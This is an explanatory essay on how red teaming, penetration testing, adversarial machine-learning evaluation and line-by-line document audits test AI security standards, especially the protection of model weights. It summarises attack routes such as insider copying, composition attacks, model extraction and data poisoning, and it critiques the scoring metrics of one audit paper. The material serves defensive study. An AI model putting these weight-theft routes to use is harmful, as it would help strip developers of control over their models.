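# Red teaming, penetration testing and adversarial machine learning evaluation as tests of AI security standards

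## AI security standards and the ways to check them

An AI security standard is a published set of requirements or guidance for protecting AI systems, their data and their infrastructure from attack. Each protective measure in a standard is called a control, such as encrypting stored data or limiting how often an outsider may query a model. Standards bodies, government agencies and research institutes write these documents. AI developers use them to plan their defences, and customers and regulators can use them to judge whether a developer has done enough.

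A recurring control in such documents is restricted access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND knew of one definite case, and a second debatable one, in which an owner permanently lost control of a model that was near the frontier at the time.

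### Three kinds of standard

Standards differ in how much they leave to the organisations that follow them. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, leaves nearly every decision to the organisation. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI risk, including security, under four broad functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it identifies its own risks, decides how much risk to accept and picks controls to match. The framework does not, for example, set specific limits on who may read or copy a model's weights.

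RAND describes a similar approach in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide for digital systems. Organisations can adapt such a framework to their needs, but without a common measure they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. RAND considers this reasonable where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem where a breach would harm society.

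*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, contains 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it. Under the key provision on model weights, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. Another provision requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify "appropriate measures" for securing models. Both are obligations, but neither sets a minimum level of protection or describes the attacker to defend against.

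RAND's own scheme grades attacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. Each security level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table shortens the definitions of the attackers, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full.

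| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Some of the level's controls on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage on servers only; logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of copies |
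| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Use of weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, state resources | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
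| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The claims are weaker at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. A single successful attack by an OC5 team would therefore not prove that a system falls short of SL5.

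To decide which controls belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get at model weights. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each control against a route in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. Real incidents support most of the 38 routes, so there is good evidence that the attacks are possible. The claim that a particular set of controls stops them rests on expert judgement, since RAND did not build a system to each level and attack it.

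The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3 and disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

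RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but others have begun to turn them into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out SL5 as additions to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Its access restriction is far more specific than ETSI's. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if other defences fail.

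### Conformity, effectiveness and four ways to fail

A company can conform to a standard, by doing everything it requires, and still have its model weights stolen. Its security measures are effective if they stop the attacks that the standard is meant to stop.

NIST makes a similar distinction for people who assess security controls. When it announced *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft revision of its manual SP 800-53A, it warned that control assessments "are not about checklists". Assessors have to establish whether an organisation has implemented a control correctly, whether the control operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. The first question concerns conformity and the third concerns effectiveness. The second falls between them, because a company may install a monitoring tool exactly as required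 and then not read its alerts.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a general procedure for information systems that is separate from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines the desired outcome in terms of the system's security and privacy requirements. An assessor can therefore confirm that the controls meet those requirements without asking whether the requirements cover the right attacks.

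Protection may fail through omission (the standard leaves out the threat), vagueness (it is worded too loosely to apply), non-conformity (the organisation did not follow it) or insufficiency (the organisation followed it and the attack still worked). The restriction on access to weights can fail in any of these ways.

A company can implement every SL2 control, and an employee with permission to use the weights can still copy and sell them. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while warning that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Because RAND discloses this gap, a careful reader can choose SL3 instead. Unnoticed gaps in a standard are more dangerous, and RAND assumes that some exist, since states in particular are likely to have methods that security experts do not yet know. A standard can also omit something that needs protecting. Brass-Gershovich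 and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and had to add six routes of attack. These include former employees and the coaxing of secrets out of staff in conversation, which securing the weights does not prevent.

ETSI's phrase "proportionate protections" is the clearest example of vagueness. One developer might let 500 employees download the weights with a password, while another lets 20 people use them through a tightly controlled interface. Both could call their protections proportionate, and the text gives an assessor little basis for contradicting either. If the first developer's weights were then stolen, nobody could say for certain whether it had broken the standard. ETSI also publishes a companion guide with examples and a document on assessing conformance, which may narrow the range of readings. But it lists both as informative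 references, so an organisation can conform to the standard without following them. RAND points out that precision has a drawback too, because a very prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its particular needs and towards a fixed list.

Non-conformity is an organisation's failure to follow the standard. For example, SL2 requires a company to keep weights on servers and off local devices. If a researcher stores a copy on a laptop and a thief takes the laptop, the standard explicitly covered the threat but the company did not comply, so the theft is not evidence against the rule. Such lapses matter a great deal in practice. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even OC1 amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. However, if most organisations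 that try to follow a rule cannot manage it, the rule is probably impractical, and the people who wrote it are partly to blame.

The most direct evidence against a standard is that a company can meet it and still be vulnerable. For example, a company might route all use of its weights through the restricted software that SL3 calls for, and a criminal group might still steal the weights through an unknown flaw in that software. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler case, the "composition attack", in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to carry data out. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The researchers' draft also requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks, but they state that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A company that met only the screening requirement could therefore remain exposed,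 so they add isolation of incoming data and investment in detection research.

Omission, vagueness and insufficiency all count against the standard, because an organisation can follow it in good faith and still suffer the theft. Knowing that the weights were stolen is not enough to tell which of the four occurred. An investigator also needs to know what the standard required, what the company had in place and how capable the attacker was. An OC5 operation may defeat an SL3 system, for example, but SL3 is not meant to stop attackers that capable.

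### Passive evaluation and active testing

NIST's *assessment method* glossary entry, which draws on SP 800-53A, lists three ways assessors gather this knowledge: examine, interview and test. *Assessment Method*, a page from the compliance publisher The Art of Service, paraphrases examining as reviewing, inspecting or analysing things to establish facts. The publisher's *Assessment Method: Interview* describes interviewing as holding discussions that clarify how something operates or yield evidence that a practice is real. NIST's *Test* entry defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual and expected behaviour.

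To check access to the model weights, an examiner would read the access policy, the list of accounts and the logs. An interviewer would ask an engineer how a colleague gets permission and who revokes it. A tester would log in with an account that lacks permission and see whether the system refuses access.

In passive evaluation, the assessor judges security by examining documents, records and settings and by interviewing people, without attacking anything. Active testing means judging security by authorised attempts to defeat it. It is narrower than NIST's "test", which also covers the login check just described, where the tester knows the right answer beforehand and tries only what the designers foresaw. An active tester looks for ways around the controls, such as a forgotten backup or a second route into the same server.

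Passive methods work well for finding non-conformity, and a close reading of the standard can expose vagueness and some omissions. Insufficiency is harder to find with these methods. Records of past breaches may reveal it, but otherwise someone has to attack the control to see whether it works. Active testing takes three main forms.

In a penetration test, assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, usually under agreed constraints, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry. They test a defined set of systems, such as the servers that store model weights, and list the weaknesses they have shown to be exploitable.

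A red team exercise is a goal-directed attack on a whole organisation. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. *Red Team Exercises* on myctrl.tools, a copy of the matching control in SP 800-53, adds that the exercise examines the organisation's ability to defend itself. A team trying to steal a model's weights might deceive staff as well as attack machines, and would report whether anyone noticed.

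Adversarial machine learning evaluation measures how a model or its defences perform against inputs or data chosen to make them fail. The attacker may craft inputs for a trained model or plant malicious examples in its training data, which ETSI calls data poisoning. The method is also relevant to the theft of weights through model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a working copy of a model from its answers without accessing the stored file.

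The testers' skill and resources limit what any of these tests can show. Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate state attackers' techniques. Nevo wants US intelligence and military agencies to run quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems. These exercises would use physical intrusion, previously unknown software flaws and the credentials of real insiders.

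### Two meanings of "red teaming"

In computer security, a red team is a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an enterprise. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry calls the group that defends the enterprise's systems against it the blue team. AI developers often use "red teaming" to mean probing a model, by hand or with tools, for inputs that make it break its rules. This work may not involve a network, defenders or any attempt at concealment, so a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model without having tested whether an attacker could steal the weights.

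AI red teams and computer security red teams have worked largely apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) charted 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer security red teams, all from an earlier review. All the AI papers recorded an attack on an AI component, while none of the computer security papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported preparatory agreements, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of conventional software. The count covers published research, so it may understate what teams do for private clients.

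Sinha and colleagues want AI testing and computer security testing to merge. Most AI products consist of a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Components that are secure individually can also fail in combination. Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that making its testers adopt the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Supporters of that view propose separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues concede that programmers can often repair a software flaw with a small change to the code, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Their case for testing the whole system still holds, because an attacker could steal the model's weights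 through either kind of flaw.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI red teaming as part of established software testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the agency, Spring and Bawa define it as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They classify it as part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which they in turn place within the TEVV that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. Their definition differs from the others because it requires an outside party, which would exclude a developer's own staff, and does not mention imitating an adversary, which Sinha and colleagues treat as the defining feature of red teaming.

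Spring and Bawa answer three claims that AI is a special case. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s, in reply to the claim that AI raises new safety questions. They answer the claim that AI needs special checks of validity and reliability by saying that the software in car brakes must also cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third claim is that AI systems behave probabilistically, so testers need many trials to find a fault. They respond with the examples of race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which operations run, and Rice's theorem, which concerns the limits of what can be proved about programs in general.

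The examples of safety and reliability are persuasive. The appeal to Rice's theorem is weaker, because the theorem concerns the limits of proof and applies even to programs that behave identically on every run. Race conditions are a better comparison, and they support the practical point that a tester learns little about the next attempt from one failed attack. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires adapting some tools and techniques, but not enough to justify a drastically different approach.

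## Auditing the text of a standard

The simplest way to look for weaknesses in a standard is to read it line by line and consider what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what each line requires. This kind of passive evaluation assesses the standard itself, whereas most passive evaluation assesses whether an organisation conforms to a standard. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) turned such reading into a repeatable method in *Compliance Cautions*, and a team at the University of Guelph in Canada later applied it to three documents about AI.

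### The line-by-line method

Stevens and colleagues audited three American standards for digital security. Publication 1075 of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) protects federal tax information. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects credit card data, and CIP 007-6, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), protects the computers behind the electric grid. They assumed an organisation follows each standard perfectly and does nothing more, and looked for "security concerns", meaning controls or policies that can lead to poor security when an organisation implements them as written.

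Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, first read the whole IRS publication independently. Each logged the exact phrase at fault, a description of the problem and any related public incidents. They then compared logs and discarded any concern they could not all agree on. To measure how closely their independent readings matched, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *How to Hack Compliance* (2020), a companion paper on methods, describes the grid they used for the calculation, which had a row for each control and a column for each researcher, with 1 where the researcher saw a concern and 0 otherwise. Alpha was 0.815 for the IRS publication and about 0.80 for each of the other two standards, which smaller groups audited. The team treats values above 0.8 as high reliability.

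The researchers then assigned each concern one of four root causes:

- **Data vulnerability:** following the text would expose sensitive information. The IRS let technicians restore a system from a backup without first checking whether an attacker had already infected it.
- **Under-defined process:** the text lacks instructions that a secure implementation needs.
- **Ambiguous specification:** readers can interpret the text in different ways. PCI DSS requires organisations to correct the weaknesses that a penetration test finds, but sets no deadline and names nobody to do the work.
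- **Unenforceable control:** nobody can enforce the text as written. The IRS required guards and badge checks around tax data, which are not feasible for staff who work at home.

The audit found 148 concerns: 81 in the IRS publication, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the NERC standard. A few of the rules made security worse than having no rule. The IRS required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their passwords down near their desks. PCI DSS imposed extra checks on organisations that had certain monitoring tools, so an organisation could avoid the checks by not installing the tools.

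Stevens and colleagues call the NERC standard the strongest of the three, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It has the fewest concerns, but it has only 79 controls, against 309 in the IRS publication and 851 in PCI DSS. PCI DSS has about 5 concerns per 100 controls, while the NERC and IRS documents each have about 26. The total number of concerns is therefore a poor measure of a standard's quality unless it is adjusted for the standard's length.

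Four compliance experts checked 49 of the concerns. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Almost all of the confirmations, 35 of 36, concern the IRS publication and PCI DSS. The NERC expert, who had helped write that organisation's standards, confirmed one of nine concerns and called seven plausible. This expert noted that other documents in the same family help protect the same systems.

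The two experts on the IRS standard worked for New York City's Cyber Command and could look for each problem on their own network, so their 17 confirmations are based on inspection as well as opinion. They rejected a concern about weak background checks because standard practice already went further than the IRS required. However, the gap remains in the text, so an organisation that does only the minimum would still have weak checks.

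### Three documents about AI

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to AI and applied it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The ICO toolkit helps organisations reduce the risks that AI systems pose to personal data. ALTAI covers the ethical use of AI, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and technical safety.

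Five auditors, none of them an author of the paper, read the documents between May 2023 and May 2024. They looked for recommendations that could compromise security if an organisation implemented them as written. As in the earlier study, they worked independently and dropped any concern they could not all agree on. Their alpha scores were 0.88 for NIST, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI.

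Four outside experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, which the team picked semi-randomly with priority for the most serious. The team kept a reviewed concern if at least three of the four experts accepted it, and excluded 12: nine from NIST, two from the ICO toolkit and one from ALTAI. Madhavan and colleagues do not report how many concerns the experts reviewed, so readers cannot calculate how often the experts disagreed with the auditors.

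The audit produced 136 concerns.

| Document | Under-defined process | Ambiguous specification | Data vulnerability | Unenforceable control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 32 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 78 |
| ICO toolkit | 9 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| ALTAI | 19 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| All three | 60 | 33 | 31 | 12 | 136 |

About two-thirds of the auditors' concerns are under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications. NIST's text uses "acceptable limits" without defining it and calls for "regular tracking" without setting a frequency. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data moves through their systems, but does not require it. ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection and leaves the reader to decide what qualifies. Such wording creates the same difficulty as ETSI's "proportionate protections".

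Some of the concerns have little to do with attacks. Under ALTAI, the auditors list the lack of a consistent definition of fairness and the possibility that users will not know whether they are dealing with a machine. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate ALTAI's weaknesses with two cases that caused harm without an attacker: the algorithm that predicted British students' grades in 2020 and an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued female applicants.

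Other examples did involve security failures, such as the Anthem data breach of 2015 and the Cloudbleed leak of 2017. Both happened years before NIST published its framework in 2023, so they cannot show what happens to an organisation that follows it. The high alpha scores do not remove this doubt, because they show that the five auditors picked out the same passages but do not show that an attacker could exploit the concerns they raised.

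### Turning concerns into scores

The Guelph study mainly adds a set of formulas to the earlier method. The auditors rated the probability of each concern from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Madhavan and colleagues calculate five measures from those ratings.

| Measure | Formula | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score of one concern | Probability × severity | How serious the concern is |
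| Risk Severity Index (RSI) | Sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns | How severe the document's risks are overall |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) of one root cause | Sum of risk scores for that cause ÷ sum of all risk scores | How much the cause contributes to total risk |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) | For each root cause, (its concerns ÷ all concerns) × its RCVS; then add the results | How exposed a system is to attack |
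| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) | (High concerns + extremely high concerns) ÷ all concerns × 100 | What share of serious risks the document leaves unaddressed |

Suppose that auditors find four concerns in a short, imaginary standard for protecting model weights.

| Concern | Root cause | Probability | Severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure for removing access when staff leave | Under-defined process | Likely (4) | Critical (3) | 12 |
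| No schedule for reviewing the access list | Under-defined process | Occasional (3) | Moderate (2) | 6 |
| "Appropriate" protection, with no definition | Ambiguous specification | Likely (4) | Moderate (2) | 8 |
| Permission to keep partial copies on test machines | Data vulnerability | Seldom (2) | Moderate (2) | 4 |

The risk scores add up to 30, so the RSI is 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, on a scale from 1 to 20. The RCVS is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 for under-defined processes, 8 ÷ 30 = 0.27 for ambiguous specifications and 4 ÷ 30 = 0.13 for data vulnerabilities. The AVPI is (2/4 × 0.60) + (1/4 × 0.27) + (1/4 × 0.13) = 0.40.

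Madhavan and colleagues give two different rules for sorting concerns into risk levels, and the gap percentage depends on which is used. The undefined word "appropriate" is a likely and moderate concern. It counts as high risk under their definition of the measure, which gives a gap of 50%, but as medium risk under the matrix they adapted from the US Army, which gives a gap of 25%.

### Checking the published scores

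The published gap percentages do not match the paper's own counts of high and extremely high concerns.

| Document | High or extremely high concerns | Gap from these counts | Published gap | Concerns needed for the published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 49 of 78 | 63% | 69.23% | 54 |
| ICO toolkit | 19 of 30 | 63% | 80% | 24 |
| ALTAI | 17 of 28 | 61% | 75% | 21 |

The two sorting rules may explain the difference. If the auditors rated five NIST concerns, five ICO concerns and four ALTAI concerns as likely and moderate, the matrix would give the counts and the definition would give exactly the published percentages. Whatever the cause, the difference affects the paper's conclusions, because Madhavan and colleagues highlight the ICO toolkit as having the largest gap, but by their counts the three documents have nearly the same gap.

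The measure's name is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The formula gives the share of the auditors' concerns that they judged serious. It doesn't measure whether anyone addressed a risk, yet according to the paper's abstract, NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". If NIST rewrote its text to remove all 29 medium and low concerns, the document would improve, but its gap would rise from 63% to 100%.

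The other summary measures have similar faults. The RCVS values of a document's root causes always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. NIST and the ICO toolkit have concerns with all four root causes and score 0.25. ALTAI scores higher, at 0.33, only because the auditors found no unenforceable controls in it, which leaves three causes. Madhavan and colleagues, however, interpret the higher score as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes.

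The AVPI mainly measures how unevenly concerns fall across the root causes. If the average risk score is the same for every cause, the AVPI is the sum of the squares of each cause's share of the concerns. This sum matches the published values of 0.29 for NIST, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.51 for ALTAI. ALTAI ranks as the most exposed to attack because 19 of its 28 concerns share a root cause. A standard with one trivial concern would score 1, the maximum, while one with 100 grave concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25.

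The RSI is the most defensible summary measure because it is an ordinary average of the risk scores, but those scores come from multiplying rough verbal ratings. A likely but negligible concern and an unlikely but catastrophic one both score 4, although the first is low risk in the risk matrix and the second is medium. The alpha scores do not show whether the auditors agreed on these ratings, because they measure agreement only on whether a concern exists. The auditors settled differences over probability and severity by discussion. In the earlier study, the researchers rated concerns in the IRS and NERC documents as significantly more likely than the experts did.

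The paper also contains plain errors. Its discussion section gives NIST a gap of 56.41%. It also gives ALTAI an AVPI of 4.23 and reports RCVS values of 8.50 for ALTAI and 5.79 for NIST, although neither measure can exceed 1. One table swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, so ALTAI appears to have 78 concerns and NIST 28. Madhavan and colleagues posted *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* in February 2025 and revised it that July, but they corrected none of these figures. Cyber Science Lab's summary page of the same title repeats the 69.23% and 80% figures without comment.

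*A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites reviews which found that hardly any security metrics have solid theory or evidence behind their claimed correlations. To support the AVPI, researchers would have to show that organisations following high-scoring documents suffer more successful attacks. Madhavan and colleagues did not test this. Their list of concerns is more useful than the scores, because anyone can look up the passage behind each concern and judge the criticism.

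### Documents written for other purposes

Two of the three documents in the Guelph audit were never security standards. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI promotes trustworthy AI, so it is unsurprising that they lack detailed security controls. Madhavan and colleagues accept this and say that they do not accuse the documents of failing to serve their original purposes. They criticise organisations that use such documents as security guides and assume that following them brings protection.

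The criticism therefore depends on how many organisations do this. Madhavan and colleagues say that many do, citing earlier publications, but they did not survey users of the three documents. Other areas provide better evidence that guidance can take on an unintended role. Stevens and colleagues report that NIST insists compliance programmes were never meant as audit checklists, yet all four of their experts had seen auditors use them that way. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

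But these examples concern documents about security, and do not show that companies rely on ALTAI or the ICO toolkit to keep attackers out. The reply is strong for those two but weaker for NIST's AI framework, which covers security among other risks, although it deliberately leaves the choice of controls to each organisation.

A related objection is that few organisations rely on one document alone. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) report in *Above and Beyond* that providers of essential services add their own measures to fill gaps in the programmes they must follow. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argues that general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, can reduce some of the risks to AI systems if organisations have guidance on applying them to AI. A company that uses ALTAI may well follow such a standard too. Two of the experts in the 2020 study said they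 could not judge a concern as if the standard were the only protection in place.

The assumption is still reasonable for judging a text, because standard writers cannot count on measures they did not require. An attack on a minimally conforming system, one built to meet the requirements and no more, relies on the same assumption. However, the assumption makes a concern found in the text a poor guide to any particular company's security.

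### What reading can establish

Document audits are good at finding vague wording, missing instructions and rules that nobody can enforce. These faults are visible in the text, and rewriting a sentence can often fix them. After Stevens and colleagues passed on their findings, the body behind PCI DSS changed the next version so that its rules would cover an organisation's whole network, not just the part that holds card data. The IRS sent only automated replies to the researchers' nine attempts at contact. The researchers found no established channel for reporting a flaw in a standard, and the US bodies that catalogue software vulnerabilities said compliance documents were outside their remit.

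Audits can also catch flaws that spread from one document to another. Nearly half of the concerns in the IRS publication came from a section copied from older versions of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice.

Line-by-line reading is less suited to finding a threat that a standard leaves out. Both teams define a concern as a fault in something the document says, so an auditor has no line to mark if the standard never mentions the theft of model weights. None of the examples Madhavan and colleagues discuss involves such theft. To find such omissions, an auditor needs an independent list of what a standard should cover. One starting point is the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which says that a standard should establish which components need securing, what threats they face and what counts as adequate protection for each. RAND's 38 routes to model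 weights could serve as a more detailed list for that one asset.

Neither team estimated how many concerns its auditors missed. The NERC expert pointed out one that the researchers had overlooked. Smaller power producers have to meet fewer controls, and attackers could use public information to find these producers. Under the unanimity rule, one dissenter can also remove a flaw from the list that everyone else has seen. Stevens and colleagues adopted the rule to save time and suggest that future teams could mediate disagreements instead. A short list of concerns may therefore mean that the standard is sound, that it is brief, or that the auditors were cautious.

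Both studies also assume flawless implementation, so they leave out failures that occur when organisations do not follow the rules. Even when an organisation follows a clear and enforceable rule, such as SL3's requirement for restricted software, reading the standard cannot show whether the rule stops an attack. A company may also respond to a vague rule with excellent security.

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. A line-by-line audit of PCI DSS can list weaknesses that might have contributed to the breach. To learn whether any of them did, or whether Target had stopped following the standard after its certification, an investigator would need evidence from Target's own systems.

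## What a passed or failed attack test proves

Reading a standard line by line produces predictions about what could go wrong, and an authorised attack on a working system can check them. If testers copy a model's weights, for example, they prove that the system has at least one exploitable weakness. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the system may be secure or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or luck to break in.

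A successful attack proves only that the weakness exists under the conditions of the test. If testers start with an engineer's login and reach the weights in three days, they have shown what a person with that login can do, but not that an outsider could get that login. Their success also does not count against SL2, because its threat model excludes insiders.

A program can withstand attack tests for years and still be vulnerable. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions. Its developers had long used fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing missed a one-line error that could crash Suricata, and a person found it by auditing the code. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, a single contestant demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari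 and Edge, despite decades of research on defences.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why passed and failed tests are not equally conclusive. A secure system is one that avoids bad outcomes, now and in the future. People can observe a breach, but they can never observe that no breach will ever happen. A breach therefore confirms that a system is insecure, but nothing can confirm that it is secure, however long it goes without a breach.

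It is easier to test whether a security rule is sufficient than whether it is necessary. For example, a rule might require three people to approve every export of model weights. A single theft from a system that follows the rule refutes the claim that the rule is enough to prevent theft. Refuting the claim that the rule is necessary would require finding a system that is secure without it, and nobody can establish that any system is secure. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but a supporter of longer passwords can always reply that a breach could still happen.

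Attacks can justify adding a control to a standard, but the absence of attacks can never justify removing one. Herley calls this a ratchet and warns that useless measures accumulate. Someone who followed the usual advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The milder claim that a measure improves security is also hard to disprove. If organisations with and without the measure suffer equal harm, its supporters can reply that it is a backup that has not yet been needed, that attackers may have chosen an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare to show up in the figures. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

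Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. For the export rule, the claim might be that testers with one engineer's credentials will steal the weights less often from systems with the rule than from systems without it. If the testers do equally well against both, the claim is false. Testing has an advantage over waiting for breaches because testers can create these conditions themselves.

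*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, by Herley and van Oorschot, extends this criticism to security research in general. *Practicing a Science of Security*, by Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), replies that the criticism relies on an outdated philosophy of science. Since the 1960s, philosophers have largely given up the idea that science consists of logical statements that a single observation can refute. Meteorology is a science even though meteorologists cannot create hurricanes on demand. Spring and colleagues recommend that researchers use structured observation, which includes case studies and natural experiments as well as controlled trials, and combine several kinds of evidence.

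They are right that refutation is rarely as simple as the logic suggests, since even a theft counts against a standard only if the organisation conformed to it and the attacker was one the standard was meant to stop. But their reply does not refute Herley's central point, because no combination of evidence amounts to observing that a system will never fail. Adding a time limit does more to reduce the problem. Herley accepts that a prediction with a deadline is testable, so events can refute a claim such as "a criminal group will steal these weights within two years".

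Böhme accepts the asymmetry and bases a working method on it. Defenders protect a system, look for an attack that still succeeds, repair the system, and improve the technique that missed the flaw. They repeat this for as long as attacks succeed. If the same method is applied to a standard, a successful attack on a conforming system should lead to a change in the standard as well as a repair to the system.

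### Three hundred failed attempts

A failed attack can still raise confidence in a system, and probability theory gives some idea of how much. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher success rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the testers can report 1% as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n trials with no events, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

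An upper bound of 1% is little reassurance if the attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). The true success rate may be much lower than the bound.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail | Chance that 500 real attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
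| 1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 4.9% |

A system in the third row would usually pass the test, but more than a third of such attackers would still succeed against it. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, the testers would need to make about 29,200 attempts without a success.

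Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean run, one with no harmful answers, is more informative about common failures than about rare ones. A run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, would be clean 0.5% of the time if the model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and 7.4% of the time if it gave them to 0.5%. A clean run therefore favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If both rates were ten times smaller, it would favour the lower one by only 1.3 to 1.
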